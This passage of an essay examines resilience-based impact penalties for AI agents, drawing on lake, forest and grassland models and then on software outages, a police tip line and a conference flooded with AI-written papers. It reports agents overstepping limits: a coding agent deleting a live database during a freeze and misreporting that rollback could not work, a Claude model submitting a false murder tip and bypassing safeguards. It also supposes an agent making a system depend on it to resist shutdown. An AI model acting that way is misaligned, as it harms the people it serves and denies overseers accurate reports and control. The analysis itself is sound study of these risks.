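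The model also differs from most side-effect problems because its agent depends on the environment for reward and loses some of that reward when the environment collapses. If the agent instead received 1 for each step of high pressure and 0.5 for each step of low pressure, regardless of the environment's state, it could let the environment collapse once, maintain high pressure forever and average 1 per step. A single penalty, however large, would not change that average over unlimited time. The exit penalty for the lake has the same fault because it applies only when the lake leaves the clear regime, which a lake that stays turbid cannot do again.

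The designer can fix this by penalising the agent for every step the environment spends in the degraded state. In this version, a penalty above 1 per step makes the agent cautious. With a penalty between 0.25 and 1, the agent lets the environment collapse, eases off until it recovers, and then starts again.

### Using up the slack

An optimiser can also exploit the slack in a constraint. If the designer of the original two-state agent allows an average of one collapse per hundred steps, the best policy uses the entire allowance by applying high pressure on about 10.5% of prosperous steps, chosen at random.

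An agent on the model lake would do something similar. Suppose the loss rate b is 0.52, each 0.001 of inflow above 0.05 earns the agent 1 point, and one storm will arrive with an average dose of 0.1. The table compares exit penalties of two weights with a large penalty for any inflow that would flip the lake without a storm.

| Penalty | Chosen inflow | Distance to the threshold | Chance that the storm tips the lake |
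|---|---|---|---|
| Only for a flip without a storm | Up to about 0.073 | 0.063 | 53% |
| Exit penalty, β = 20 | 0.070 | 0.165 | 19% |
| Exit penalty, β = 100 | 0.064 | 0.275 | 6% |

The exit penalty makes the agent stop adding fertiliser earlier, but only once the penalty for adding more would exceed the gain. Human managers work to similar limits. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, note that regulators hold pollution close to caps that balance industry profits against public risk. Holling warned in 1973 that aiming for the largest sustainable catch might make a fishery steadier but less resilient.

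*Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes a 1988 model by Reed in which the whole stock can collapse. Depending on the circumstances, this risk can make the optimal harvest either more cautious or more aggressive. Leaving more fish in the sea may make a collapse less likely, but those fish are lost if the stock collapses anyway.

Reinforcement learning agents in conservation models have kept some distance from tipping points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on a simulated ecosystem that deteriorates unless the agent acts to protect it. The ecosystem tips when a measure of environmental stress rises from 0.19 to about 0.215, and recovers only if the stress falls to 0.165. The agent receives a larger reward when the ecosystem is in better condition, and the cost of protection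 rises with the square of the effort.

A fixed rule that exactly offset the deterioration left the ecosystem so close to the tipping point that random variation pushed most of the 100 simulations over it, and the rule applied too little effort to bring them back. The trained agent put in a lot of effort at first and earned less than the rule until about step 200, but its ecosystems stayed slightly farther from the tipping point, and it rescued most of those that tipped anyway. In three of the 100 simulations it gave up because the ecosystem had declined so far that a rescue would have taken too much effort.

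The agent had no resilience penalty. It kept a margin because its reward included the value of a healthy ecosystem. The same reward led it to abandon three ecosystems because their expected value no longer covered the cost. People who wanted those ecosystems restored almost regardless of cost would have needed to give them a higher value.

In a simulated fishery without a tipping point, another of their agents earned almost as much as the mathematically optimal policy while leaving slightly more fish in the sea. This may reflect limited training rather than caution, because the difference was greatest at stock sizes the agent had rarely encountered in training.

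The obvious fix for an agent that uses up all the slack is a safety margin. If the designer caps the lake's inflow at 0.06, the agent will go to 0.06 and stop, and the storm then has a 3.6% chance of tipping the lake. But the cap is safe only while everything else stays the same. If a run of dry years reduces the loss rate b by 10%, the inflow at which the lake flips falls from 0.0735 to 0.0584, so the lake turns turbid at 0.06 even without a storm. Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues (2015) similarly argue in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems* that a level of harvesting or pollution that is safe now may have to come down as the climate changes. The margin should therefore apply to the distance from the threshold, which someone has to recalculate as conditions change.

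A margin also depends on the model used to estimate it. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* compares two models. In the simpler one, light harvesting led to a sustainable outcome from every starting state. When the model included biodiversity's effect on how the ecosystem functions, some starting states did not lead to a sustainable outcome. Designers could allow for such errors by setting a limit at the cautious end of its uncertainty range, but the limit may then be too strict to guide decisions. For the proposed planetary limit on biodiversity loss, the cautious end is 90% of the original number of individuals. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* reports an estimate that much of the Earth's land has already passed this limit. Most ecosystems still function, so either the damage has yet to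 appear or the limit is too cautious.

### Small harms that add up

The exit penalties add up to the correct total when one agent raises the inflow in small steps and is penalised for each. The total can be wrong when several agents share a lake. Suppose five agents each raise the inflow by 0.004, and each designer compares the lake with only that agent's change to the lake with no changes. Each rise alone adds 0.0064 to the chance that a storm tips the lake, so the five penalties total 0.032 before weighting. Together, the agents raise the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07, which adds 0.18 to that chance, so the penalties total less than a fifth of the added risk.

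Harm can also build up in a part of the system that the penalty does not measure. In a model of Lake Mendota described by Carpenter and colleagues, phosphorus collects in the sediment as the inflow rises. When the inflow exceeds about 1.84 grams per square metre a year, phosphorus shifts sharply from the sediment into the water. A penalty based only on the water would largely miss the build-up.

A system's long record of absorbing changes doesn't guarantee that it will absorb the next one. Holling describes a small crater lake in Italy that stayed unproductive for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland and then to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake soon became rich in nutrients. We can't tell from this record whether the earlier changes had weakened the lake or the road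 affected something they had not.

A shared budget would deal with the five agents. If together they may add 0.05 to the exit probability, the inflow can rise to about 0.064 and no further. A budget set in exit probability also covers different kinds of damage, such as a blocked outlet or bare banks, as long as the model includes them. Separate budgets for each kind would be less reliable, because many causes act together. *Regime Shifts in the Anthropocene* concludes that even halting climate change or the expansion of farming would not prevent most regime shifts without other action.

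The budget must also last as long as the damage. A phosphorus allowance that reset every January would leave out the phosphorus still in the sediment from earlier years. The agents would have a reason to claim their shares early, before others used up the budget, so someone would have to decide how to divide it.

### Putting out every fire

An agent can also reduce its penalty by preventing disturbances. Suppose a forest has a 50% chance of fire each year. A fire less than ten years after the last one only clears the undergrowth, but after ten or more years without fire, enough fuel builds up for the next fire to turn the forest into shrubland. An agent can put out 95% of fires before they spread. The table gives the chance that the forest becomes shrubland within the period the penalty covers.

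| Forest at the start | Period | Without firefighting | With firefighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just burned | 10 years | 0% | 0% |
| Just burned | 50 years | 2% | 62% |
| Ten years without fire | 1 year | 50% | 2.5% |

Over ten years, the exit penalty does not discourage firefighting, so any reward for saving timber would make the agent start. Once the fuel has built up, a single year without firefighting has a 50% chance of destroying the forest, so an agent that looks one year ahead will keep putting out fires until one escapes.

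Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, describe this pattern in human institutions. Their "pathology" is the loss of resilience that occurs when managers reduce a system's natural range of variation. Early success makes it worse, because agencies cut research and monitoring to concentrate on efficient control, and society comes to depend on that control. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, compares three major works and adds that managers often respond to the resulting damage with more of the same treatment, which makes it harder for them to change course. Holling (1981), in *Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience*, found that firefighting had followed the same pattern as budworm control, with fewer fires in the short term but a risk of larger and more expensive ones later.

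Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) distinguish fuel build-up from a more immediate effect of firefighting, the suppression bias, in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. Crews can put out mild fires more easily than intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly intense. To isolate the suppression bias, the researchers simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions with different levels of firefighting.

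With the most aggressive firefighting, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought them. Average severity rose by as much as it would after about a century of modelled climate change.

These figures describe the fires that escape suppression, and the total area burned still fell. The suppression bias could therefore make the average fire worse without increasing the number of severe fires. It does harm where plants and animals need frequent mild fires, but a penalty on total severe damage would not detect it.

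Firefighting can also work. In a model of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that strong, active firefighting reduced the burned area by up to about 89%. Firefighting also helps the invented forest if fires are naturally rarer. With a 20% chance of fire each year, the forest turns into shrubland after 47 years on average without firefighting and after 111 years with it. This is because the forest often goes ten years without a fire even when nobody fights fires.

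One repair is to use a longer period in the penalty, which can reverse the agent's choice, as in the 50-year row. The period must be longer than the fuel takes to build up, so the designer has to know about the fuel. Where nobody has that knowledge, Holling and Meffe recommend keeping the critical types and ranges of natural variation. Kreider and colleagues tested a similar policy, in which crews let mild fires burn and concentrate on the more intense ones they can still control. Compared with no firefighting, it reduced the share burned at high severity by about 15% to 17% on average. An agent could follow the same rule, but it would have to accept some visible damage every year.

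### Systems that need the agent

*Coerced regimes* (Angeler, Chaffin and colleagues, 2020) explains that eastern red cedar used to be rare in the grasslands of the North American Great Plains because fire kills it so easily. The cedar spread after settlers began suppressing fires in the 1850s. Managers now keep patches of grassland open by burning and cutting, but seeds constantly arrive from the surrounding trees, and the patches would soon become shrubland if the work stopped.

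Angeler and colleagues call this a coerced regime, one that lasts only because people constantly intervene. Other examples include acidified lakes treated with crushed limestone, and cotton fields in the Arizona desert that depend on subsidies and on water brought hundreds of kilometres from the Colorado River. The researchers propose measuring coercion by how much management a regime needs.

An agent could meet a resilience target by making the lake depend on it. Suppose it raises the model lake's inflow to 0.08, where no clear-water state exists, and runs a treatment plant that holds phosphorus at 0.2. The plant has to remove 0.0145 units of phosphorus per unit of time, about 18% of the inflow. As long as it can also remove whatever storms wash in, the exit probability is zero and the agent incurs no penalty. The lake would not stay clear if the agent were switched off, so people would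 have a reason to keep it running, and the agent might gain a reason to resist shutdown.

To prevent this, the designer can calculate the exit probability as if the agent stopped work now. The lake at an inflow of 0.08 is then certain to turn turbid, and the agent receives almost the full penalty. The calculation must cover a long enough period, because the lake changes slowly near where its clear state used to be. Without the treatment plant, phosphorus takes about 36 units of time to rise from 0.2 to 0.6, so a penalty covering 20 units could miss the collapse.

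This repair should not discourage an agent from looking after a system that was already failing. Angeler and colleagues argue that coercion is neither good nor bad in itself and is sometimes the best option left, as with medication for bipolar disorder. The designer can allow for such cases by also calculating the exit probability for a world in which the agent never acted. Cedar would take over the grassland in either case, so an agent that burns and cuts the cedar is not penalised. The agent at the lake is penalised because the lake would have stayed clear if the agent had not acted.

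But the grassland agent would also incur no penalty if it suddenly stopped. By then, people who relied on it might have sold their equipment and lost the skills to take over. A separate rule could require notice and a handover.

It also matters whether a coerced system can become independent again. Kittel and colleagues call states where the system would stay desirable without management a "shelter". In a "backwater", managers can keep the system desirable forever but can never bring it to a shelter. The lake with the treatment plant is not in a backwater if the agent can still reduce the inflow. A designer could accept permanent management in a backwater but penalise the agent for it wherever a shelter can be reached.

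### Set ranges

Some AI researchers propose giving agents homeostatic objectives, modelled on the way animals regulate body temperature or hunger. The agent tries to keep several quantities near their targets and gains nothing by going past them. A simple version of the reward is

reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of each quantity. Squaring makes one large departure worse than several small ones, so the agent has a reason to attend to whatever is farthest from its target. If the lake agent had a target for the harvest, it would stop adding fertiliser once it reached that target, even if the lake could take more. This removes much of the incentive to use up the slack. However, an agent might still go to extremes to make sure that it stayed on target.

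Holling's point about fluctuation becomes a problem when the target applies to the ecosystem itself. The expected squared distance from a target has two parts:

E[(actual − target)²] = (average − target)² + variance

An agent that has brought the average to its target can improve its reward only by reducing the variance. In the budworm forest, that would mean preventing the outbreaks that keep spruce and birch alive.

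Carpenter and colleagues tested the effect of reducing variance in models of a lake, a fishery and a grazed savannah. In the lake, a manager made small adjustments to the phosphorus supply to offset recent shocks. This reduced fluctuations over periods shorter than about six years but increased slower ones, and the lake left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load. The fish population and the grass also collapsed under less pressure when managers smoothed out short-term changes. In the savannah, the opposite policy of reducing slow fluctuations and accepting more year-to-year variation kept the grass abundant at every cattle density tested.

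But fluctuations are not always protective. In these models, the danger came from moving variation into longer swings, which can carry a system over a threshold. An agent that reduced fluctuations of every length, for example by making all storms smaller, might make the lake safer. *Should I stay or should I go?* found a similar trade-off in a model of people who hunt and gather in several habitats. Moving between habitats steadied each person's food supply in the short run but narrowed the range of conditions under which the whole system was safe.

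A range is less risky than a single target because the agent has no reason to act while the system stays inside it. The range has to be wide enough to include normal fluctuations, such as budworm outbreaks, but narrow enough to stay inside the basin of attraction. For the lake, the designer could set a minimum distance of 0.3 between the clear state and the threshold, and let phosphorus rise and fall with the weather. The agent would then have to keep the inflow below about 0.062, but would have no reason to remove phosphorus after every storm.

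## Does the idea carry over to software, institutions and societies?

Most AI agents edit code, send messages and fill in forms, so they are more likely to damage databases, offices and public life than lakes. To protect such a system's resilience, a designer has to know whether it recovers by itself after a disturbance, whether it has distinct regimes, who repairs it, and whether shocks happen often enough to estimate their distribution. The table compares these systems with the model lake.

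| System | Returns by itself? | Distinct regimes? | Who repairs it? | Can anyone estimate the shocks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lake | Yes, below the threshold | Yes, at some inflows | Nobody has to | Yes, except the largest storms |
| Software | Only where engineers have built recovery in | Sometimes | Engineers and users | Yes for worn-out disks, hardly for attacks or agents' mistakes |
| Institutions | Partly, through routines | Unclear | Staff and members, often by changing the rules | Rarely, because many shocks are new |
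| Societies | Disputed | Disputed | People with different aims and unequal power | Not for collapses |

### Deleting a backup

Suppose a company's database has a 5% chance of failing within a year, and its backup has a 10% chance of not working when needed. The company then has a 0.5% chance of losing its data for good. If an agent that is short of disk space deletes the backup and cancels the nightly backups, the chance rises to 5%, but customers notice nothing.

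The usual measures of harm barely register this. Compared with inaction, the only differences are a missing file that nobody was reading and a cancelled job. Reachability hardly changes either, because the agent could make a new copy while the database is intact, although any older versions are gone. But the exit probability rises tenfold. This is the same kind of damage as partly damming the lake's outlet, and it is the clearest case outside ecology for a resilience penalty.

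In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit destroyed a live database but left the means of recovery in place. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. According to his public posts, it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing, then told him that a rollback could not restore them. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

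The data came back, so the harm would count as small under a recovery test. But the database recovered because engineers had built a rollback feature and Lemkin used it despite the agent's advice, not through its own dynamics, as a lake does. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss might have been permanent. A measure of the database's resilience should therefore include the people who repair it and what they know, and a false report to them can do as much damage as deleting a backup.

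This kind of resilience is easy to overestimate. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake. According to GitLab's own account, none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably, so an agent that only counted the methods would have thought the database much safer than it was. The company recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

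Engineers can test resilience more easily than ecologists can, because they can copy a system, break the copy and see whether it recovers, without risk to the original. Netflix went further and wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shut down its own live servers at random, so that its engineers would have to build services that survived such losses. These frequent small failures kept the services from depending on every server working, much as frequent mild fires keep fuel from building up in a forest.

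### Software with two regimes

Some software also has regimes in the ecologists' sense. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes services that a brief overload pushes into a failed state, where a feedback keeps them after the overload ends. The feedback often comes from retries, when programs resend requests that got no answer.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and users normally send 450. If a surge overloads the server, nearly every request times out, and the users' programs send each one a second time. After the surge, the load is 900 requests per second, so the server catches up. Now suppose an agent raises the setting from two attempts to three, perhaps to make the programs more reliable. After the same surge, the load is 1,350, and the server stays overloaded. Like the lake, the system shows hysteresis, because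 it fails only when users send more than 1,000 requests per second but then recovers only if they send fewer than 333.

In normal operation, no requests fail, so no program retries and the two settings look identical. The agent's change has no visible effect, but it has given the service a second regime. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) attributes at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this kind of failure.

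A designer who knows the server's capacity and the retry setting can calculate the threshold, which most ecologists cannot do for a lake. This is harder when a service's parts belong to different companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's support chatbot. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third drafts a response to the crisis. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though each component may have worked roughly as its makers intended.

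Each company in such a chain typically sees and controls only its own part. Neumann and Singh compare the chain to a blended soup, because it can be impossible to tell which ingredient caused a bad taste, or whether the combination did. Agents that choose their tools as they go make this worse, because the chain may differ each time. Neumann and Singh offer an argument and an invented case, but don't measure how often such cascades occur. If they are right that usually nobody can observe the whole chain, then usually nobody has the model needed to estimate an exit probability. A designer could still protect particular parts, such as backups, access controls and limits on retries.

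### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it were a witness. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

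Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The tip line had absorbed the disturbance, since no detective spent time on the tip and the line continued to work as before. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of incident, including one in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal.

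The police disagreed, pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7. It took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it.

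Penalties on lost resilience and on state deviation would both have been close to zero. But an institution has rules about what people may do to it and what they must tell it afterwards, and someone can break those rules without weakening the institution. Lying to the police about a murder is wrong even when a filter catches the lie. Ecology has no counterpart to this because people have no duty to be honest with an ecosystem.

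The delay also matters for resilience, because an institution adapts only to disturbances that its staff know about. If the filter had missed one tip in ten and agents had been sending many, detectives would have followed false leads for almost three months without knowing why. In an invented example, detectives can check 100 tips a month and usually receive 40 genuine ones and 20 false ones. If 200 more false tips get through and the detectives cannot tell which tips are genuine, they will check only about 15 of the 40 genuine ones. Witnesses who never hear back might then stop reporting what they know, and might not start again when the false tips stop. That lasting change would resemble a second regime, but one tip is no evidence that the Philadelphia line has a threshold beyond which this would happen.

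One incident is also not enough to estimate the distribution of such shocks. A person who sends a false tip usually sends only one, but a model runs in many copies, so the same fault could affect thousands of forms on the same day. The police could learn little about this risk from records of past human hoaxes.

### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a much more visible disturbance. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 contains 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worried that it could no longer discuss each paper properly, and that some speakers would not be able to answer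 basic questions about their own results.

The committee changed its rules before the papers arrived. Authors may appear on at most five submissions, must give their names and must post their papers publicly. One author must also explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

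Whether STOC has absorbed the disturbance or entered a new regime depends on whether one defines it by its purposes or by the processes that control it. The committee says STOC exists to select the best papers and to give researchers a place to learn about new work. If it still does both in June 2027, it will have absorbed a doubling of submissions. Under Holling's definition of ecological resilience, however, a system has entered a new regime when different processes control its behaviour, and here they do. Writing a proof used to take so much time and understanding that few people submitted weak papers, and the committee could rely on the field to moderate itself. The committee now relies partly on caps and videos. On this reading, STOC is a coerced regime, like the grassland that managers keep open by cutting cedars.

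The lack of evidence for hysteresis weakens the case for a regime shift. The committee describes its rules as experiments. If writing papers became difficult again, it could vote to restore the old rules, and nothing suggests that submissions would have to fall far below 800 first. The number of papers may have risen in step with the ease of writing them. If so, there was no threshold, and the committee was responding deliberately to a large change in conditions. It is also too early to say whether the response worked, because authors will not learn which papers the committee has accepted until February 2027.

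How a conference responds to a flood of papers seems to be a matter of choice. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama et al., 2026) replaced the ban with a rule that allows such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it. Unlike two lakes with the same equation and inflow, which behave alike, two committees facing the same flood of papers can adopt different rules, so a model of one conference may not predict another.

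The disturbance itself was also hard to forecast. STOC's committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new rules, but received more than 1,600 even with them. The committee also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in successive years. Projecting the first rise forward at the same rate would have given about 33,000. A cap at one conference may also increase the load on others. An author with twelve papers can send five to STOC and seven elsewhere, and this would count as an improvement under a penalty that protected only STOC's resilience.

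### Harms that build up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could also be accumulative. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust might each be survivable, but they could build up and reinforce one another, gradually making society less resilient until an event it could once have survived caused an irreversible collapse.

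The argument has the same form as the lake example, in which inflow rises until an ordinary storm pushes the lake into a different state. It also explains why judging incidents one at a time may mislead, since each would look as harmless as the Philadelphia tip.

Accumulation alone is not enough for a collapse, however, because people also repair damage. Suppose AI-related harms reduce public trust by h points a year, and institutions restore a fraction r of the lost trust each year. If H is the trust lost so far, then

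dH/dt = h − rH

and the loss levels off at h/r. With h at 2 and r at 10%, it stops at 20 points. With r at 4%, it stops at 50. For a collapse, there must be a threshold below that level, or repair must weaken as the damage grows. The second condition is plausible if the harms affect the institutions that do the repairing, such as newspapers, courts and election offices. Kasirzadeh's emphasis on interactions between harms is therefore essential to the argument, and a list of separate incidents, however long, would not establish it.

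Nobody has measured r or located such a threshold. Disagreement over thresholds is hard to settle even for lakes, where researchers can compare hundreds of cases and experiment on a few. There are fewer modern societies, they differ more from one another, and none has an untouched neighbour for comparison. Any society that is still functioning fits the hypothesis, because the trigger may not have come yet. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to watch for lasting damage to institutions, but it doesn't provide a number that a designer could use in a penalty.

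Many small actions can have this kind of effect through a physical mechanism, as they do in the Mekong River basin. Dams hold back sediment that would replenish the delta, and pumping groundwater makes the land sink. A few dams on tributaries may hardly affect the river as a whole, but the effects of many dams add up, and the delta is now at risk of drowning. In *Towards a global sustainable development agenda built on social–ecological resilience*, Scown, Craig and colleagues (2023) use the case to argue that governments should manage the whole basin together. Most of the delta is in Vietnam, which has little control over what upstream countries build, and better knowledge of the threshold would not change that.

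### Purposes, conflict and power

Many social scientists think resilience theory has no good way to describe this kind of inequality. In *Why Resilience Is Unappealing to Social Science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) argue that several of its basic ideas do not transfer to societies. Ecologists can often agree on where a lake ends and what keeps it clear, but a society has no such obvious boundary, and saying it has a function assumes that its members share a purpose. Many sociologists abandoned that assumption decades ago because it made conflict look like a malfunction.

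A measure of resilience would count a rail strike, for example, as a disturbance, which the railway has absorbed once trains run as before. But the strikers stopped the trains because they did not want to go back to the old pay and hours. Penalizing an agent for reducing the railway's resilience would favour the company, though the designer never decided that it should. The agent would lose reward for helping the strikers organise, but not for helping the company outlast them.

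Cote and Nightingale (2012) make a related objection in *Resilience Thinking Meets Social Theory*, arguing that resilience research concentrates on the design of institutions and pays too little attention to the power relations and values that determine how those institutions work. In *The Applicability of the Concept of Resilience to Social Systems*, the sociologist Debra Davidson (2010) stresses that people can anticipate a danger and act together to avoid it, though some have much more power to do so than others. The STOC committee did this when it foresaw the flood of papers, debated intensely and voted. A theory of feedbacks could be used to describe the result afterwards, but the members could not have used it to decide how to vote.

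Resilience researchers give these matters some attention. Scown and colleagues compiled 43 factors that affect the resilience of societies and their environments, including participation, transparency and trust. They compared these with the 169 targets of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and found that 13 factors, including trust, matched none of the targets. They judged the matches by debating among themselves, and counted even weak connections.

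But the list treats trust and participation as ways to make a system resilient, whereas the critics want to know who decides what the system is for. Scown and colleagues observe that most education targets, such as building schools and teaching all children to read, do not reflect resilience factors. They call these targets critical and laudable, and want to add others about learning to govern a changing environment. An opponent could cite this finding as evidence that much of what people want from a society has little to do with its resilience.

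The objections are strongest against applying one measure to a whole society, and much weaker where people already agree on what a service is for. Hardly anyone wants a hospital's power supply or an emergency phone line to fail, so a designer can penalise an agent for making such a failure more likely. Even then, people who depend on the service may disagree about who should pay for a spare generator.

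### Judgement instead of a formula

AI developers' published guidance does not contain an impact penalty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to consider, among other things, how severe, reversible and likely a harm is, and how many people it would affect. Claude should take special care before a destructive action, because that is when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Since waiting also has drawbacks, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to ask a question or keep its choices reversible while it continues to work.

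OpenAI took a similar approach in the September 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI told models to control and communicate side effects, especially ones that might be costly or hard to undo. Agents that work alone for long periods were to agree with their users on which side effects they could cause and when they had to stop for approval.

An agent that follows such guidance well doesn't need to know a threshold. It can understand what a backup is for and ask before deleting one, recognise that a police form should not include an invented witness, and distinguish a rail strike from a broken signal. This avoids many of the problems with formulas, including the need to choose a baseline and a weight β for every system in advance.

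But this depends on the agent noticing that there is something to ask about. An agent that raises a retry limit from two to three may see no danger, and its user may approve the change because they see none either. Even if each decision is sensible, harms may still add up across thousands of agents. Anthropic partly addresses this in the constitution by asking Claude to avoid damaging the mechanisms that support good government, public discussion and collective decisions. That comes close to protecting a society's capacity to repair itself, but it leaves Claude to judge what counts as damage.

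Models also fail to stop when they should. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour it disclosed in October 2026 to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The constitution tells Claude that it is better to report that a task seems impossible than to get around a safeguard. (Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, before it published the constitution, so the tip is not a direct test of that document.)

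Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Without that access, a model under evaluation cannot send a police department a false tip, even if its judgement is poor.
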